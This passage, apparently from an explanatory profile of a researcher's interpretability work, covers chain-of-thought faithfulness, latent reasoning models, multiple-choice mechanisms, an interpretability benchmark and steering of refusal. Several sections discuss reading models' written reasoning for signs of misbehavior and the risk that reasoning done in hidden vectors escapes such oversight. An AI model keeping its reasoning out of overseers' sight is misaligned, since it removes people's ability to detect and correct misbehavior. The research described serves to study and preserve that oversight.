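| Social, wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| General, correct | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| General, wrong | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its plausibility rating in every case, by more than a full point for correct answers. Arguments in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones. These effects roughly canceled out, so the average rating changed by 0.1 on the social questions and not at all on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt something obvious when someone argues that it is "plausible".

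That drop may have a more ordinary explanation, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study and the movement is toward the middle of the scale. Comparing people who read the argument for an answer with people who read the argument against it avoids this problem. Their ratings of the same answers differed by about 0.6 to 1.1 points, a large effect for a few sentences on a question of common sense.

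The team also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Supporting arguments swayed the models more than they swayed people, raising the models' ratings by about 0.6 points on average for both correct and wrong answers. The study covers only English questions, human raters in the United States and arguments written by GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o because it won a small preference test, so other models may be less persuasive.

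### Reasoning before the answer

In the studies of T5 and GPT-3, the explanation came after the answer. Models now often write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so these steps can affect the answer, but they don't have to. According to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), a visible chain of thought may omit or distort information that influenced the answer.

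One way to check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. But researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that different measures give different results on the same data.

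Written reasoning also takes a lot of computation, since a model may produce thousands of tokens for a single question. This has led some researchers to build latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate steps in vectors and never turn them into words. The worry is that nobody can read those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examine whether this worry is justified in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Dilgren is a master's student at Maryland whom Wiegreffe advises.

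### Whether latent reasoning models need their reasoning

In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two types of latent reasoning model, Coconut and CODI. Both feed the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would first convert it into a word. During training, Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors one stage at a time. CODI doesn't need these stages because it learns to reason in writing and in vectors together, using the written reasoning to teach the vector reasoning.

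They built each type on two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B (about a billion), and allowed six latent steps per question. The three datasets were GSM8k-Aug, which contains arithmetic word problems, and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles use invented words. In a typical one, the model is told that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, along with many irrelevant facts, and has to say what Tom is.

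To find out whether the models needed the latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the reasoning early and forced an answer. The table shows how much of its reasoning a model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing.

| Dataset | Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama 3.2 1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
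| ProsQA | GPT-2 Small | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 Small | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer without any latent steps. This was surprising because they had done so well on ProsQA, where Coconut on GPT-2 got 98% right, compared with 74% for written reasoning and 76% for a model that answered immediately. Earlier researchers had argued that the latent vectors let the model explore several paths through a puzzle at once.

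But Coconut had trained on worked solutions, and the model that answered immediately had not. To control for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in all three ways, using the same training data for each. Coconut on GPT-2 then scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without latent steps. In every combination they tried, the difference on the logic puzzles was at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier advantage over immediate answers therefore probably came from the difference in training.

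The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each vector in the original models with an average one, accuracy fell by 6 to 32 points, so these models use their latent steps. Yet in the models trained to answer all three ways, latent reasoning clearly beat immediate answers in only one of four cases, and written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four.

### Reading the latent steps

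Because the logic puzzles didn't require latent reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable steps only in the arithmetic problems. They compared each vector with the words and numbers in the model's vocabulary and kept the ten closest matches. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and its vectors matched the solution closely:

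| Position in the latent reasoning | Relevant numbers among the closest matches | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | Numbers to multiply |
| 2 | 30 (closest match) | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | Numbers to multiply |
| 5 | 40 (closest match) | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 7 | 70 (closest match) | 30 + 40 = 70 |

They wrote a program to do this for more than a thousand problems by working backward from the answer. For Carmen's puzzle, it looks for 30 and 40 somewhere before 70, then for 10 and 3 before 30, and for 5 and 8 before 40. It counts the solution as found only if every step is there. The models rarely represent the plus and multiplication signs, so the program ignores them.

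When the models answered correctly, the program found a complete valid solution 65% to 93% of the time. It could take starting numbers such as 10 and 3 from the question if they were missing from the vectors. Without that allowance, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 65–71% to 8–17% for the other three models, which mostly store the results of their calculations rather than the numbers that go into them. The allowance seems fair, since the model can always look back at the question, but the 65% to 93% range depends heavily on it.

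A lenient enough search would find a solution to anything, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time.

When the models answered incorrectly, the program found a valid solution in only 24% to 36% of cases. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. Coconut correctly calculated 5 × 8 = 40 but answered 140, as if she had been losing money. The correct answer, 60, was also among the closest matches but ranked lower. Longer solutions were also harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program's success rate when the model answered correctly fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones.

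This method requires knowing the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method that proposes steps and tests them by changing the question. In one problem, the number closest to one vector was 17, which the model could have computed as 22 − 5 or as 5 + 22 − 10. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the 17 changed as each formula predicted. The formula 22 − 5 passed all three checks, and the other passed one.

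On 460 suitable problems, this method found a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one check, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It succeeded far less often on wrong answers, so unreadable reasoning may be a useful sign that an answer is wrong. Coconut's reasoning was much harder to read on the larger Llama model, where the success rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

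Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence from their first method correlational, and they don't claim that either method proves the model used the steps it found. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues provide some separate support for this by replacing stored results inside one CODI model and confirming that its answers depended on them. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Both are far smaller than even the GPT-3 of 2021, and they learned from worked solutions that people can read, so it would be natural for them to keep a compressed version of those solutions. If a model developed latent reasoning some other way, that reasoning might be much harder to read. Wiegreffe (2026) presented her group's continuing research on latent reasoning models in a talk at Maryland in September.

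### The Coefficient Giving grant

Wiegreffe's $270,000 grant from Coefficient Giving funds research on whether written reasoning will stay informative as models improve. People and automated systems already read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehavior. That works only if a model has to reason in writing to do difficult tasks. Wiegreffe told the University of Maryland that researchers often assume dangerous tasks will continue to require written reasoning. She considers the assumption plausible, but says "we don't yet have strong empirical evidence" for it.

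In the project, Wiegreffe and her collaborators plan to measure how much written reasoning models need as problems get harder, and how well a human or AI can supervise a model with less of that reasoning to read. They will also look for training methods that make a model depend on the steps it writes. The logic puzzles are a small example of why the need for reasoning should be measured, since the latent models had six steps available and could answer without any of them.

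## Tracing behavior to the inside of a model, and making use of it

Multiple-choice questions were one of Wiegreffe's main test cases at Ai2 for studying the inner workings of models. Developers routinely use these questions to evaluate language models, but some models change their answers when the choices appear in a different order or have labels other than the letters A to D.

### Probability on the listed choices

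A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, not only to the listed answers. Suppose the question is what someone should use to submerge themselves in water, and the choices are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". The model may put some probability on "bath" or "bathtub". "Puddle" could then score higher than "whirlpool bath" even though the various wordings for a bath have more probability in total. Ari Holtzman and colleagues had proposed that this competition between wordings makes models look worse than they are.

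Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the competition can't matter. Say the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to "puddle", it would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, other wordings can't change the answer as long as

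$$1-\sum_{\ell} P(\ell) \;<\; P(\text{top choice})-P(\text{runner-up})$$

where the sum covers all the listed choices.

They tested six models on three sets of questions. Listing lettered choices in the prompt, along with one worked example, raised every model's total probability on the choices to nearly 100%, but didn't always raise accuracy. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, probability on the choices and accuracy rose together for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 (rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98), probably because these models were trained to follow instructions. For OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which were trained only to predict text, the correlation was −0.84. These two did best when the prompt didn't list the choices.

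In her research statement, Wiegreffe calls this "conclusive evidence" that competing wordings don't unfairly penalize models in practice. The evidence is strong for prompts that list the choices. When those prompts include two worked examples, the competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-trained models. The evidence is weaker for prompts that omit the choices, because much of the probability falls outside the answer choices and the inequality often can't rule out the competition.

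### How models choose a letter

So a model can put nearly all its probability on A, B, C and D and still pick the wrong one. It has to work out the answer and also match it to a letter. To find where this happens, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run of a model with the value from another run. Each layer of a Transformer passes on a vector for every token. The procedure is:

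1. Ask the model "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with yellow as choice A. It answers A.
2. Ask again with yellow as choice B. It answers B. Save the vector that one layer produces at the last token, just before the answer.
3. Repeat the run from step 1, but overwrite that layer's vector with the saved one.
4. Do the same for every other layer.

If the answer changes from A to B in step 3, that layer's vector carries information that determines the letter. Because nothing else about the run has changed, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation.

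The corn question comes from Colors, a task that Wiegreffe and colleagues designed so that the prompt includes the answer. Every model could name the color when asked directly, so mistakes on the multiple-choice version must come from the format. The researchers also used MMLU and HellaSwag, the second of which has the model pick the most plausible continuation of a text. Each question came in 12 versions, which combined four positions for the correct answer with three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X.

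They then analyzed one successful model from each of three families, Olmo, Llama and Qwen. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching the early layers didn't change the answer, but patching layer 24 did. A single attention head was responsible for the effect at that layer.

The letter itself emerges later. Wiegreffe and colleagues converted each layer's vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. The correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so Olmo apparently selects an answer first and then takes several layers to turn it into a letter. Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer noticeably affected the answer letters' scores, and some of those favored particular letters. The other main part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), raised the scores of all four letters about equally. An MLP processes each position separately,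 whereas attention can use information from the list of choices.

When the answer choices were labeled Q/Z/R/X, Olmo and Qwen went through an additional adaptation stage. They first put some probability on A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the correct label (at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen). Wiegreffe's research statement describes three stages in models that answer well, but the paper reports the adaptation stage in only two of the three models, and not for the labels 1/2/3/4.

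To see what differs in models that fail, Wiegreffe and colleagues examined saved copies of an Olmo model from different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on Colors jumped from near chance to near 100%, but it still did poorly on the harder questions. A low benchmark score can therefore come from missing knowledge or from trouble with the format, and a task as easy as Colors can separate the two. Soon after the jump, the model favored the correct letter over the others by only a small margin, which widened with further training. On harder questions, the margin stayed small even in the finished model. It is less clear whether small margins cause the failures, because the patching experiments used only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions.

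### How often a fact appears in the training data

Merullo's internship with Wiegreffe looked at where a model's internal structure comes from. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts with three parts, such as "Miles Davis", "plays" and "trumpet". A model normally goes through many complicated steps to get from the musician to the instrument. For some relations, though, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

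$$o \approx Ws+b$$

Here $s$ is the model's vector for the musician, and $o$ is the vector from which the model produces the instrument. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation.

They then used the formula to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". The share of such edits that work is the relation's causality score. They tested GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, and compared the scores for about two dozen relations with how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. Because OLMo's training data is public, the team could search about 2 trillion tokens and count these co-occurrences up to any saved point in training.

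The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject occurred and 0.59 for the object. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached this level early or late in training.

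Models can also state facts correctly without storing them in this simple form. OLMo 7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. The stars and their constellations had occurred together just 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to work backward from a model's structure to its training data, which companies often keep secret. They trained a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only GPT-J's answer probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. Estimates of how often two terms occurred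 together were barely better than guessing the average.

The edits change the model directly, but the link with frequency is still a correlation because the study didn't change how often any fact appeared. Relations that come up often may also be simpler in other ways. In her research statement, Wiegreffe said she was altering training data to test whether frequency is the cause.

### A benchmark for interpretability methods

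Researchers had developed many methods for finding the important parts of a model, but they usually tested each one on different tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare these methods. The benchmark, which Wiegreffe co-led, includes an expanded version of her Colors task. Other tasks include arithmetic, school science questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

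The circuit track is about finding a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, that can produce the model's behavior. The test keeps the circuit and overwrites everything else with values from a different input. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

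For example, suppose "Mary" is 5 points ahead of "John" in the full model and 5 points behind when nothing is kept. A circuit that puts "Mary" 3 points ahead scores (3 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.8.

A larger circuit can score better just because it includes more of the model, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at many sizes, starting from 0.1% of the connections. They summarized the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find the parts that help performance. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuit is from reproducing the full model's behavior, including its mistakes, so 0 is best.

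The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Its distance from the full model ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Surprisingly, actually patching each connection was not always better. On the Mary and John sentences, its distance was 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen. It is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss effects that depend on several together.

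The dispute over attention was hard to settle because nobody had a correct explanation to compare with. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem in one case by training a model to contain a circuit they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method overall scored 0.71 at identifying the known connections, and a close variant scored 0.81. Random scoring got 0.44.

The causal variable track tests whether a particular part of a vector stores a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers replace that part with its value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If it does store the carried 1, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer. These are the averages across layers for the carried 1 and for the position of the correct choice in the color questions:

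| Part of the vector replaced | Position, Gemma 2 | Position, Llama 3.1 | Carried 1, Gemma 2 | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 | 77 | 31 | 54 |
| Selected single numbers (neurons) | 63 | 66 | 33 | 47 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 51 | 58 | 32 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 44 | 46 | 29 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search did best in most of the tests, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. The more important result is that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking vectors down into parts that people can understand, did no better than the vector's original numbers. The tests cover only concepts that researchers specified in advance, so they don't measure how well autoencoders reveal unexpected ones. No method clearly found the carried 1. The models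 may not add that way, or they may store the digit in a form that these methods can't detect.

Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. A public competition later in 2025 produced some further gains, though only four teams entered. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging several circuit methods often worked better than using one, and that nonlinear methods improved the results for causal variables.

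### What "mechanistic" means

Despite the benchmark's name, researchers disagree about what makes interpretability mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four meanings:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between its input and its output;
- any research on a model's internals;
- research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew largely out of AI safety;
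- all interpretability research.

Only the narrowest of these definitions requires causality. It includes the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern such as "ABABA" by finding what followed "A" earlier. It excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, and studies that only correlate internal values with inputs or outputs. Wiegreffe and her coauthors use the word in this sense in the multiple-choice study. Some researchers have a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads.

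Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish research on image models from methods that highlight important pixels. The research moved to language models in 2021, but language researchers had already been studying neurons, attention and internal vectors for years. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, and established researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Many of those researchers later adopted the label, as it attracted students and funding.

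Some of the resulting distinctions make little sense. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited it to. Saphra and Wiegreffe want the two communities to work together more closely, and they credit the newer one with making interpretability popular.

### Whether interpretability should be useful

A causal finding can be correct and still have no practical use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Wiegreffe and Saphra, argue that researchers should also judge interpretability by what it allows people to do. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions toward goals outside interpretability.

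They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to detailed instructions. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Methods for editing a model's stored facts rate highly on both, as does a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The multiple-choice study would rate lower on validation because, although Wiegreffe calls the attention heads it found good candidates for targeted control, it doesn't test such control.

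Orgad and colleagues group the barriers into three kinds:

- **Incentives.** Researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it, and reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering.
- **Methods.** Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or compare interpretability methods only with each other. When one benchmark, AxBench, included ordinary alternatives, prompting and further training often steered models better.
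- **Deployment.** The tools require expertise and usually access to a model's internal values, which companies rarely give outsiders for their most powerful models.

Orgad and colleagues also respond to several objections. David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. They agree that such work is valuable, and want usefulness to be a common standard but not a requirement for every study. Others hold that safety is the only proper goal, and that better performance could make AI more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues reply that the field should serve the people who use models, which includes both safety and performance, but they say little about the danger.

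The most serious objection is that interpretability may not work better than simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research have no decisive evidence that it does. They recommend comparing it directly with prompting and further training, and point out that the field is young. The comparisons are a better answer than the field's youth, because they could also show that a method isn't worth using. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues had likewise argued for a "pragmatic" approach, working on specific problems instead of only trying to reverse-engineer models.

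### Steering and bias research at Maryland

At Maryland, Wiegreffe wants users as well as developers to be able to control models. She told UMIACS that people might one day adjust a trait such as agreeability "via a slider" instead of repeatedly rewriting their prompts. Steering could make this possible, but a slider would have to work better than asking the model to be less agreeable.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied why steering works in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, using models' refusal of requests as a case study. They found that steering acts mainly through the MLPs and the information that attention heads pass along, and hardly at all through the attention scores, which determine which tokens the heads draw information from. Wiegreffe's broader aim in studying refusal is to make safeguards harder to bypass.

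Another project applies the same approach to bias. Wiegreffe shares its one-year seed grant of just under $120,000 with the linguist Naomi Feldman and the computer scientist Rachel Rudinger, according to the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *CS Researchers Receive AIM Seed Grant*. The university's AI institute provides half the money, and the researchers' own units provide the rest.

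The team has found that language models share many human cognitive biases. In people, one such bias is anchoring, in which an unrelated number influences an estimate. The researchers suspect that the same susceptibility to irrelevant information lets racial and gender stereotypes affect hiring or college admissions decisions. Wiegreffe's part is to find the model components that respond to such information, so that users could switch them off without harming the model's other abilities.

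She says the main difficulty is that irrelevant context influences models inconsistently. A component that matters for one résumé may not matter for the next. Switching it off also wouldn't guarantee that a model ignores race or gender, because the information could still reach the decision through other components. During the year, the team plans to expand its collection of cognitive tests, try different interventions and use the results to apply to the National Science Foundation for a larger project.
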